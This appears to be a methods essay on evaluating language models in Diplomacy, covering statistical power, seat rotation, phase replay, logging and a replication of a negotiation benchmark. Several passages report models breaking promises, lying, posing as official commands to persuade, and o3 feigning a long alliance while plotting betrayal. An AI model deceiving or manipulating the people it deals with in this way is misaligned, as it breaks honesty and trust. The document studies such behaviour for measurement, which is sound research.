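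The same argument applies to Diplomacy. Eight games can reveal faults in the harness or in the judge model's labels, or give weak evidence that one model betrays its neighbours. They cost $100 for a model at o3's price. Duffy and colleagues present their overall betrayal rates as a "preliminary analysis", which is fair for eight games per model. Their conclusion that the models have "distinct behavioral phenotypes", such as aggressive or diplomatic, is harder to defend on that evidence.

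The defence no longer applies once someone uses the result to rank models or decide which one to trust. Suppose researchers compare 100 pairs of models, of which 20 really differ. With 20 per cent power, they will detect four of the real differences and raise four false alarms among the other 80 pairs, so half of their significant findings will be wrong. With 80 per cent power, they will detect 16 with the same four false alarms, so only a fifth will be wrong.

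Confirmation also has to come from new games. If eight games suggest that Kimi-K2 breaks more promises than Gemini, adding 28 more and testing all 36 together would count the first eight as evidence for the claim they suggested, even though luck may have produced the difference. At o3's price, eight exploratory games with each of four models cost $400. Testing the most interesting 10-point gap on 36 new games with each of two models costs another $900, before any savings from a cheaper design.

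## Getting more evidence from the same budget

A team that can afford 36 games per model still has to choose the seats, opponents and game length. It can also rerun single phases for a small fraction of the price of a full game. These choices can make results cheaper or less variable, but most also narrow the claim the results support.

### One seat and one set of opponents

By always testing models as France against copies of Devstral-Small, Duffy and colleagues keep differences between seats and opponents out of their comparisons, but the results then apply only to France. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports scores for every seat against GPT-5.4, from about ten games per seat. As France, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the study's own agent finished level, with 3.12 and 3.10 supply centres. As Turkey, Gemini averaged 1.86 and the agent 3.00. Over all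 seven seats the agent led by 2.96 to 2.72, and a test with France alone would have missed this lead. (The lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could still explain it.)

The country a model plays could affect its promise-breaking rate even more than it affects its score, because models break more promises to their neighbours. Austria has rivals on almost every side, while Turkey starts in a corner, so the same model might have a higher promise-breaking rate as Austria than as Turkey.

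An agent's score also depends on its opponents. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, tested a fine-tuned model in no-press games, with one agent in one seat and six copies of another in the rest. They scored each seat by squaring its number of centres and dividing by the sum of all seven squares, so seven equal seats would get 14.3 per cent each. Their model averaged 29.4 per cent against copies of DipNet, an older program trained on human games, and 23.0 per cent when they drew the agents at random from a pool of five. They left two weaker agents out of the pool to keep it competitive, and including them would probably have raised the second figure.

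A team studying betrayal could have every tested model play equally often against each of three or four small open-weight models. This would support a broader claim, but differences between opponents would add to the margin of error, as differences between prompts do.

Using small models as opponents saves a lot of money, but a weak opponent may believe an implausible promise or fail to retaliate after a betrayal. If a model breaks its word against such opponents, this shows only that it does so when betrayal carries little risk.

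### Rotating the seats

A block of seven games, one in each seat, removes the restriction to France. The next table shows which of two models, A and B, plays each seat first. The team uses one small model for all six opponents in block 1 and a different one in block 2.

| Seat of the tested model | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | A, then B | B, then A |
| England | B, then A | A, then B |
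| France | A, then B | B, then A |
| Germany | B, then A | A, then B |
| Italy | A, then B | B, then A |
| Russia | B, then A | A, then B |
| Turkey | A, then B | B, then A |

The schedule takes 28 games. Each model plays every seat twice, meets both sets of opponents and goes first in half of its games. The team should shuffle the seat order within each block and plan for a multiple of seven games per model, such as 35 or 42 instead of 36.

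Rotating a model through the seats reduces precision only slightly. A full block covers all seven seats, whereas a handful of prompts only samples the possible prompts. If results vary about as much in every seat, 35 rotated games estimate a model's average over all seats about as precisely as 35 games played as France estimate its average as France.

To get this precision, the team has to compare A and B seat by seat. Suppose promise-breaking rates have a standard deviation of 15 points within a seat, and the seat averages have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard deviation across all games is then 17 points (√(15² + 8²)). A team that ignores the seats would need 46 games per model instead of 36 to detect a 10-point gap. The drawback of rotation is that the team learns little about any single seat from five games.

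A team should not change the tested model's seat and another condition at the same time. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), the tested model controls Russia when four models share the board and Germany when five do. Comparing two models tested in the same set-up is fair. But if a model does worse with five models than with four, the cause could be the extra model or the move from Russia to Germany.

### Ending the game earlier

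A game that ends in 1912 has 24 movement phases instead of the 50 in a full game, so the same budget pays for about twice as many games. Each game yields fewer promises, but later promises add little information because they resemble earlier ones from the same game. With 40 promises per full game, a promise-breaking rate of 45 per cent and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, 20 full games give a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, while 42 short games at the same cost give about 3.

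However, short games may end soon after the unowned centres run out, and so leave out the betrayals that matter most. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* caps games at 20 phases, including retreats and adjustments, which is between four and seven game years. When GPT-5.4 played all seven seats, the players together owned an average of about 33 of the 34 centres at the end. The cap therefore left little or no time when players could gain centres only by attacking one another.

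A short game also leaves less time for the players' ratings of one another to polarise. Kimi-K2 did not invade Italy until Spring 1908, so if the game had ended in 1907, the agreement would have been recorded as a success. Duffy and colleagues suggest running the benchmark to a later year to separate the models' scores more clearly.

A team that shortens its games should stop the harness after 1912 but leave the end year in the prompt at 1925, so that the models don't plan last-minute attacks for 1912. The team can then continue a random quarter of the games to 1925 from their stored states and check whether promise-breaking rises in the later years.

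### Replaying one phase

Saved-position replay avoids the cost of the earlier phases by starting from a stored game.

1. The team saves everything that the models would need to continue: the board, the order history, the messages, and each seat's diary, goals and ratings.
2. It chooses one thing to change, such as a line in the prompt, a message or a diary entry.
3. It restores the position and runs one phase with the original text, then restores it again and runs the phase with the change. It repeats this 30 to 120 times for each version, with a new seed each time if the model accepts one.
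4. It applies the same coding rule to every run and compares the two versions.

Ordinary game records may not be enough for the first step. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* also has models negotiate from a given phase, and its game records contain each phase's board, orders, results and messages. But the harness gives each model private notes as well, and a replay without them would start from a different prompt.

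Suppose Turkey has promised to support Italy's attack on Trieste, and the team wants to know whether a counter-offer from Austria would make Turkey less likely to do so. The team runs the phase 60 times without the offer and 60 times with it. Turkey supports Italy in 48 of the runs without the offer (80 per cent) and 33 with it (55 per cent). The offer lowers the rate of support by 25 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 41 points. Earlier events in the game can't explain the difference, because they are identical in all 120 runs.

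The team can start the replay before or after the negotiation. If it restores the position after the negotiation and repeats only Turkey's order call, every run tests the same promise and needs only one call. If it starts before the negotiation, Turkey may make a different promise each time or none at all.

The starting point matters most when an experiment runs two models in turn from the same position. A model that enters after the negotiation starts with a promise that another model wrote, so its orders don't show whether it keeps its own promises. Starting before the negotiation solves this, although the diary will still contain the first model's opinions.

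Duffy and colleagues estimate that replaying one phase uses about 1/80 as many tokens as playing a full game to 1930, and that 120 replays cost less than $10. A game to 1930 has 60 movement phases and a benchmark game has 50, so a replay uses closer to 1/67 of the tokens of a benchmark game. If that ratio also holds for a game with one o3 seat, a replay costs about 19 cents and 120 replays cost about $22, less than two full games. Replays of late positions cost more because their prompts are longer.

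### The persuasion study

For their persuasion study, Duffy and colleagues replayed one negotiation phase from a position they constructed for Spring 1920. Turkey tried to win over six players that rated it as an enemy. Its prompt assigned one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, a lie, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a message posing as an official command. Three models took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials per method, and Mistral-Small played everyone else.

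Lies and apologies worked better than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness. The false commands changed ratings about as often as the best of the other methods, but by more than twice as much. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini had little effect except with the false commands.

Any move away from "enemy" counted as a success. Because that is the lowest rating, random changes could only raise it and so add to the successes. A control in which Turkey negotiated without a prescribed method would have measured this drift, but Duffy and colleagues don't list one. The drift was probably small, because the honest arguments had success rates close to zero.

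The study also measured players' ratings of other powers instead of their orders. A player that upgrades Turkey from enemy to unfriendly may still attack it, and running the order calls as well would have shown whether the attacks stopped. The study also doesn't measure how often a model chooses to lie, because the prompt included an instruction to lie.

The results come from one constructed position and one target model. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that other models may respond differently. Testing only one position is just as limiting, because players might respond to Turkey differently in 1903, or if only two of them were hostile. More trials in the same position would not show whether they would.

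### More positions or more replays

The benefit of adding positions can be calculated in the same way as the benefit of adding games. If a team replays K positions R times each, the variance of its average result is

Variance = between-position variance ÷ K + within-position variance ÷ (K × R)

The first term comes from differences between positions and the second from differences between replays of the same position. More replays reduce only the second term. The table assumes both standard deviations are 15 points, so both variances are 225.

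| Positions | Replays of each | Total replays | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 15.1 points |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 7.6 points |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 4.5 points |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 2.7 points |

Replaying a single position 120 times gives the rate in that position with a standard error of 1.4 points. As an estimate for positions in general, the same result has a standard error of about 15 points, so it distinguishes a loyal model from a treacherous one barely better than chance. Dividing the same 120 replays among twelve positions, with ten replays each, reduces that error to 4.5 points.

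The within-position standard deviation will often be higher than 15 points. If each replay has a yes-or-no result, such as whether Turkey supports Italy, and 30 per cent of the results are yes, it is 46 points. The standard error then rises to 6.0 points for twelve positions and rises only slightly, to 15.6, for one position.

Comparing two prompts takes fewer positions than estimating a general rate. Both prompts are tested on the same positions, so differences in how tempting those positions are cancel out, and only the variation in the prompt's effect remains. If that effect has a standard deviation of 6 points across positions, twelve positions with ten replays per prompt at each give a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference. One position with 120 replays per prompt gives 6.3 points.

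Each position should come from a different game, since two positions from the same game share its wars and alliances. If the team has to play those games first, the most economical number of replays is

Replays per position = √[(within variance ÷ between variance) × (cost of a position ÷ cost of a replay)]

With equal variances and an o3 game that costs 67 times as much as a replay, this gives about eight replays per position. If the games already exist, for example in the public data from the harness study, positions are almost free and the team should use as many as it can, with at least two replays of each to separate the two kinds of variation.

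### Choosing the positions

Replaying only the positions in which a model betrayed an ally overstates how often it does so. Suppose a model betrays an ally 5 per cent of the time in nine out of ten positions and 60 per cent of the time in the tenth, for an average of 10.5 per cent. More than half of the positions where a betrayal took place will be of the 60 per cent kind, so replaying them will give a betrayal rate of 36 per cent.

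To avoid this, the team can select positions using only what was known before the players wrote their orders. For example, it could require that the tested seat has at least three units, rates a neighbour as friendly or better, and can reach one of that neighbour's centres. A program lists every qualifying position, groups them into early, middle and late years, and draws one per game at random. Nobody looks at the orders until the draw is complete.

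If all the positions come from Kimi-K2's games, Gemini will start with wars and diaries from Kimi-K2's play. Drawing half from each model's games treats the two equally. The team should also report how many positions met the rule, so readers can tell whether the results describe a common or rare situation.

Dramatic positions are still useful for explaining individual games. A team could replay Spring 1908 to find out whether Kimi-K2 nearly always invades Italy from that position or whether the invasion was an unlikely sample. The replays wouldn't provide a betrayal rate for the model.

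### When full games are still necessary

Replay suits claims about the immediate effect of a prompt, message or diary entry in a defined set of positions, such as "Under this prompt, the model withdraws promised support more often." It can also show how much a model's orders vary when everything before them is the same.

Replaying tempting positions can't show how often a model gets into them. Suppose model A betrays its ally in 60 per cent of tempting positions and model B in 30 per cent. If A is in such a position in 10 per cent of phases and B in 40 per cent, and neither betrays an ally otherwise, A betrays an ally in 6 per cent of phases and B in 12 per cent. The replays would make B look like the safer ally even though A betrays its allies less often over a whole game.

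Alliances also form and collapse over several years. A single phase is too short for a victim to retaliate, for other players to stop trusting the traitor, or for a model to prepare an attack while promising peace. Replaying several phases in a row captures some of this behavior. A replay that followed Kimi-K2 from its demands in Fall 1906 to the invasion in Spring 1908 would need four movement phases and cost about 1/17 as much as a benchmark game. Testing claims about how a model treats its allies from the opening to the endgame still requires full games.

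A team can combine the two methods. At o3's price, 36 full games cost $450. For $350, the team could instead play 28 games in four complete seat blocks. For about $84 more, it could draw one position from each game and replay it eight times under each of two prompts. With eight fewer full games per model, the smallest gap between models that the team could reliably detect would grow from about 10 to 11 points. In return, it would measure the effect of the second prompt with a standard error of about 1.8 points, on the assumptions above.

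## Seeds, records and attempts at replication

A study with rotated seats, several prompts and randomly drawn positions leaves many choices to chance. The team's own program makes these choices, so the team can repeat them exactly even if the provider doesn't accept a seed. The team can't regenerate the models' replies this way, so it has to save them.

### What the harness can draw from a seed

In Softmax's league, the program uses a seed to assign countries to entrants. The players address one another only by country name, such as France or Russia, so no entrant can recognise an ally from an earlier game. The organisers can still use the seed afterwards to work out who played which country.

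A team that compares models can draw several other choices from seeds.

| Choice | What the program draws | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | The tested model's country in each game | Giving one model the easier corners of the map |
| Opponents | The model in each of the other six seats | Matching one model with weaker opponents |
| Message order | The order in which a prompt lists messages from the same round | Letting server speed decide which message comes first |
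| Prompt variant | The wording used in each game | Saving the best wording for one model |
| Saved position | One qualifying position from each game | Picking positions with a known betrayal |
| Labelling order | The order in which the judge model reads the games | Labelling one model's games after the judge has changed |

Message order is the easiest of these to overlook. All seven models write at the same time, but the next prompt has to list their messages one after another. If the harness lists them as they arrive, server delays can change the order, so Italy may read Austria's threat before Turkey's offer in one game and after it in another.

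Each random choice should have its own seed. Suppose one generator makes all the draws, and the harness also uses it to pick a random delay before each retry. A single timeout in game 3 then uses up a number meant for game 4, and every later seat assignment changes. The team can avoid this by hashing a label such as "study 7, game 12, opponents" to get each seed. It should also publish the finished schedule, because another version of the random-number software might produce different draws from the same seed.

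If game 12 of model A and game 12 of model B use the same seeds, both models play the same country against the same opponents with the same prompt. The team can then compare the two models game by game.

A second team can use the seed list to set up game 12 again, but it can't make model A write the same letter to France, because the text is sampled on the provider's servers. The team can therefore repeat the design exactly but reproduce the games only statistically.

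### One record for every call

The log should record every attempt to get a reply, including failed ones. The following example, with invented values, records the retry of Italy's failed support order. Italy's model again named a French army in Paris instead of the one in Burgundy.

| Field | Example | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Game, phase, seat and call | Game 12, Fall 1903, Italy, orders, attempt 2 of 2 | Linking the orders to the messages before them |
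| Harness seed and prompt variant | 7-12, variant 3 | Rebuilding the design |
| Full prompt | 31,900 characters | Rerunning the call and checking what Italy knew |
| Raw reply | Reasoning, then "A TYR S A PAR - MUN" | Recoding the promise |
| Model requested and returned | model-a, model-a-2026-08-14 | Detecting that an alias has moved |
| Host | The provider's own API | Separating a new host from a new model |
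| Settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, limit 8,000 tokens, no seed | Rerunning the call under the same conditions |
| Request ID and fingerprint | req-58121, none returned | Asking the provider about a fault and detecting a new configuration |
| Time and duration | 14 September 2026, 14:02:11 UTC, 21.4 seconds | Matching the call with incident reports and finding slow replies |
| Tokens | 7,980 read, 1,530 written, 1,210 of them hidden | Calculating costs and detecting changes in reasoning length |
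| Error | No French army in Paris | Telling a mistake from a refusal |
| Order sent to the engine | A TYR H, supplied by the harness | Re-adjudicating the game and marking default orders |
| Hashes of code and prompt template | 9c41e2, b07d55 | Detecting prompt drift |

The army in Tyrolia supports a move from Paris to Munich in the raw reply but holds in the final order. A later researcher who has the raw reply and the error can code the promise as attempted instead of broken.

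A researcher can re-adjudicate a game by feeding each phase's final orders into the engine, starting with Spring 1901, and comparing the resulting board with the stored one. A mismatch points to a missing order, an altered record or a different version of the engine. The game's header should therefore include the engine version, the map, the rules and the reason the game ended.

The easiest way to find drift is to sort the records by time. If a model's average reply falls from 1,500 tokens to 400 on one day, the team should repeat its drift test even if the returned model name stays the same.

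An empty fingerprint field can mean that the provider did not return a fingerprint or that the harness did not save it, so the log should use separate values for "not returned" and "not saved".

The record should also identify which program gave each order. In Softmax's league, two scripted players, expander and hedgehog, can fill a seat, and they take over every seat when no language model is available. This keeps the league running, but a researcher who didn't know about it could attribute a script's orders to a model. The replay page loads only recent rounds, and the league had reached round 475, so checking a claim about an early round may require a saved copy.

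Storage is a weak reason for leaving out the prompts. At about four characters per token, a game's 1,750 calls, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, take up about 67 megabytes. A study of 72 games would need less than 5 gigabytes before compression.

### What the log can't contain

In the example, the provider counted 1,210 tokens of reasoning from Italy's model that the researcher never saw. That text may have discussed attacking France, or it may have contained a failed attempt to find the French army on the map. Some providers supply a summary of the reasoning, but it can leave out the part that matters. The log can therefore prove that a seat's order conflicted with its promise, but not that the model meant to deceive.

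Asking a model for its plan before its public message gives some evidence of intention. *When Agents Lie* did this in six repeated games, with separate steps for the private intention, the public announcement and the action. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 per cent of the deviations from the announcement were already in the private plan. For GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick, the share was at least 96 per cent in two of the games. But the study found that this share was not a fixed property of a model, so it may not hold for broken promises in Diplomacy. A requested plan may also differ from the model's hidden reasoning.

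With a complete log, the harness can replay a game by reading the stored replies instead of calling the models. This incurs no API fees, works after a provider has retired the model and should produce the same boards every time. A second team can use the replay to find errors in the harness or to apply a new definition of betrayal.

A team can't test a finding again by playing back its logged games. If Kimi-K2 happened to fight Italy in five of its eight games, every playback will contain the same five wars, and the sample will still be eight games no matter how often the team replays them. The team also can't use the log to find out what would have happened after a different message, because the log contains no reply to the new prompt.

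### The published harness and its data

The harness study's code and game results are in separate public repositories. Outsiders can use them to check the study, but only as far as the fields the team saved allow. The harness evidently recorded more than the moves, since Duffy's account of building the game includes a screenshot of the diaries and ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash as France and o3 as Italy, as each plotted to betray the other.

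Anyone who downloads the data can use four tests to find out what they support.

1. Feed the orders of one benchmark game into the engine and calculate France's score. If the boards match, the move record is complete enough to re-adjudicate that game.
2. Recalculate Kimi-K2's promise-breaking rate of 51.2 per cent from the labels in its eight games. If the data contain the messages but no labels, a judge model has to label them again, and the result may differ.
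3. Find the complete prompt for an order call late in a game. It would settle whether the models could read the negotiation messages when they wrote their orders.
4. Find an order that the engine rejected, and the reply that contained it. Without such replies, nobody can separate failed attempts from broken promises.

A second team also needs the temperature, the model names returned by the API and the dates of the calls to rerun the experiment under the original conditions. It needs the identifier of the code version used for the published games too, because a repository link normally opens the latest version.

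### A replication of a negotiation benchmark

No one appears to have published an independent rerun of a Diplomacy result with language models. Softmax's league is a new experiment with its own rules for messages and pledges, so a different result there would not refute the harness study.

The nearest replication concerns another negotiation game, Scoreable Games, which Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a benchmark for language models. Six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project, such as the height of a tower. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total that it will accept. After 24 rounds of proposals, the leading party makes a final offer. At least five parties must accept a deal, including two that have a veto. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 possible deals meet this standard, and 12 satisfy all six parties.

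*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) ran the basic game 20 times with each of 14 models. Only Llama-2-13b and Mixtral 8x7B were also in the original study. The GPT-4 figures come from the original, so the replication mainly tests whether the findings extend to other models.

#### Faults in the software

The original study reported how often models revealed their secret scores. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the program caused most of the leaks in their own runs. If a reply lacked the tags around its public answer, the program showed the model's private notes to the other parties, and the judge model could then record a leak. A Diplomacy harness that counts a timeout as a betrayal makes a similar error.

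Another fault raised the success rate. When the program couldn't read the leading party's final offer, it used that party's last readable offer. The replication corrected this.

The two models tested in both studies reached deals much less often in the replication. Llama-2-13b fell from 57 per cent of games to 30 per cent, and Mixtral 8x7B from 65 per cent to 30 per cent. The corrected scoring may explain part of the drop, as may the replication's use of quantized models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. Chance is a third possibility. If the original Mixtral figure also came from 20 games, two identical set-ups would produce a gap at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between the three explanations.

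If the new code finds no usable public answer, it stops the game, logs a failure and leaves the game out of the averages. If a model fails in 5 of 20 games and reaches a deal in 9 of the other 15, its success rate is 60 per cent across completed games but 45 per cent across all games. A research team that excludes Diplomacy games with many errors should publish both rates.

#### What held and what did not

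Carrasco Pollo and colleagues reject the claim that the benchmark allows an objective comparison of models. Their strongest evidence comes from changing the scenario. Mistral-Small reached a deal in 16 of 20 basic games but in none of 20 games in another scenario, while GPT-4o mini did so in 11 of 20 games in each. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0 and 11, so a ranking from the basic game alone would have hidden a serious weakness. A Diplomacy ranking based only on games played as France could hide one too.

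Their evidence from prompts is more mixed. They tried 16 combinations of prompt components and warn that a different combination could reverse a comparison. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5 to 65 per cent, a wider range than chance would usually produce, but Qwen2.5-72B's range of 80 to 95 per cent could be due to chance. Qwen had the higher rate in all 16 combinations, so none of them reversed this comparison.

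The choice of measure reversed the ranking of the two models. When a deal had to satisfy all six parties, GPT-4o mini did at least as well as Qwen in every combination, with 27 successes in 320 games against Qwen's 5. Someone who prefers broad agreement could call GPT-4o mini the better negotiator on the same evidence.

The replication also includes a small test of repeatability, because both models appear to have played the basic game with the full prompt twice. GPT-4o mini scored 55 and 60 per cent, and Qwen scored 85 and 90 per cent, so each model's two scores differ by one game in 20.

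A second claim was that the games are diverse and easy to adjust. Lower minimum scores and fewer parties led to more deals, as in the original, so the games are easy to adjust. But they seem less diverse than claimed, since all five supplied scenarios concern construction projects, as do ten new ones the team generated with the original prompt.

The third claim was that models act greedily or obstructively when prompted to, and that this harms the group. The first half of the claim held. A greedy party scored higher, and a party targeted by an opponent scored lower. When all parties were greedy, Qwen's success rate fell from 85 to 15 per cent.

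Carrasco Pollo and colleagues say they confirmed the whole claim, but their figures for GPT-4o mini conflict with the second half. When one party tried to block a deal without targeting anyone, this model's success rate rose from 55 to 90 per cent, whereas GPT-4's had fallen from 81 to 63 in the original study. The rise may be partly chance, because the team made many comparisons, but the harm to the group was still not consistent across models.

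Missing records prevented an exact comparison in two places. The original study did not publish its reduced prompts, so the replicators wrote their own. It also described a simple rule-based player that improved its most important issues first, but gave no code or definition of "important". The replicators' substitute, which picks issues at random, reached a deal in 63 per cent of basic games, compared with 37 per cent for the original player. It also did better than GPT-4o mini's 55 per cent, which shows why benchmark scores should be compared with those of a simple program.

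### The same open-weight model in every study

A reference model helps a team tell whether a new result comes from the tested model or from changes in the test setup. The team chooses an open-weight model, keeps its files, and has it play the same set of games in every study. If its results change by more than chance would explain, the harness, the opponents or the judge model has probably changed.

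The team must also keep the serving software and the precision of the weights the same. Most of the larger models in the Scoreable Games replication ran at 4 or 8 bits, so their results could serve as a reference for later studies that use the same quantized versions, but not for studies that run the models at full precision.

A reference can also connect studies from different years. Suppose model A broke 45 per cent of its promises in 2025 and model B broke 55 per cent in 2026. If the reference's rate rose from 40 to 50 per cent between those years, both models are 5 points above it, and the apparent 10-point gap between them disappears.

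This adjustment makes the estimated gap less precise. With 28 games for each result and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the raw gap is 4.0 points. Subtracting the reference results raises it to 5.7 points. The adjustment also assumes that the change affected the reference as much as the tested models, which may be wrong if a new prompt worsens the play of small models only. Playing A and B in the same weeks is better when both are still available.

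Scripted players are an even cheaper reference for comparison. If their scripts make no random choices, seven of them should produce the same game every time, so any difference between runs probably comes from the engine or the harness. Researchers can't use these games to detect changes in how models process messages, though.

An independent team could start by rerunning the comparison of the baseline and V3 prompts, because Devstral-Small, which played all seven seats in those games, is an open-weight model. At about 75 cents a game, 20 new games with each prompt would cost about $30.

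### Two public claims about Claude

*Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, a newsletter Every published in June 2025, the week of the launch, described Claude as peaceful and o3 as treacherous. It reports that the Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat. According to the newsletter, o3 played Italy in one game and told Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played Germany, that they were allies for more than 40 game years while plotting against it. In another sequence, o3 led a coalition against Germany while secretly protecting it, and then won the game.

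Every makes a stronger claim on Product Hunt, where it says Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone", than in its launch article, where the word "often" allows for exceptions. It puts the number of games at "dozens" in the newsletter and "countless" on Product Hunt, and gives no betrayal rate for Claude or o3 in any of these accounts.

A post that circulated through the link-sharing site Digg in September 2026 claimed the opposite, that Claude models lie and betray the most. No original post, game data or game count has surfaced, so the claim remains a lead for further research. Even if good data support it, both claims may be true, because the games could have differed in several conditions.

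- *Models.* Every listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. A post written 15 months later may concern other versions.
- *Opponents.* Every mixed 18 models from several companies. A model may keep its word with cooperative opponents and break it with hostile ones.
- *Seats.* The newsletter mentions that DeepSeek's R1 changed its personality with the country it played. If Claude does the same, a different mix of seats could change its reputation.
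- *Prompts and length.* An aggressive prompt gives a model more reason to attack, and a game of 40 years offers more chances to betray than a game of ten.
- *Measure.* Every told stories about alliances and attacks. Counting false statements or broken promises could rank the same games differently.

Both headlines could result from the choice of measure alone. Suppose Claude makes 60 promises in a game and breaks 12, while o3 makes 20 and breaks 10. Claude has broken more promises, but its rate is 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for o3. Reports that Claude broke the most promises and that o3 was the less reliable ally could therefore both be true.

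The texts can also change. Every's launch article lists an update date of 20 September 2026, so a dated copy would help anyone comparing it with a later claim. If Anthropic still serves Claude Opus 4, a team could test the apparent reversal directly by playing it and a newer Claude model in the same seats, against the same opponents and during the same weeks.
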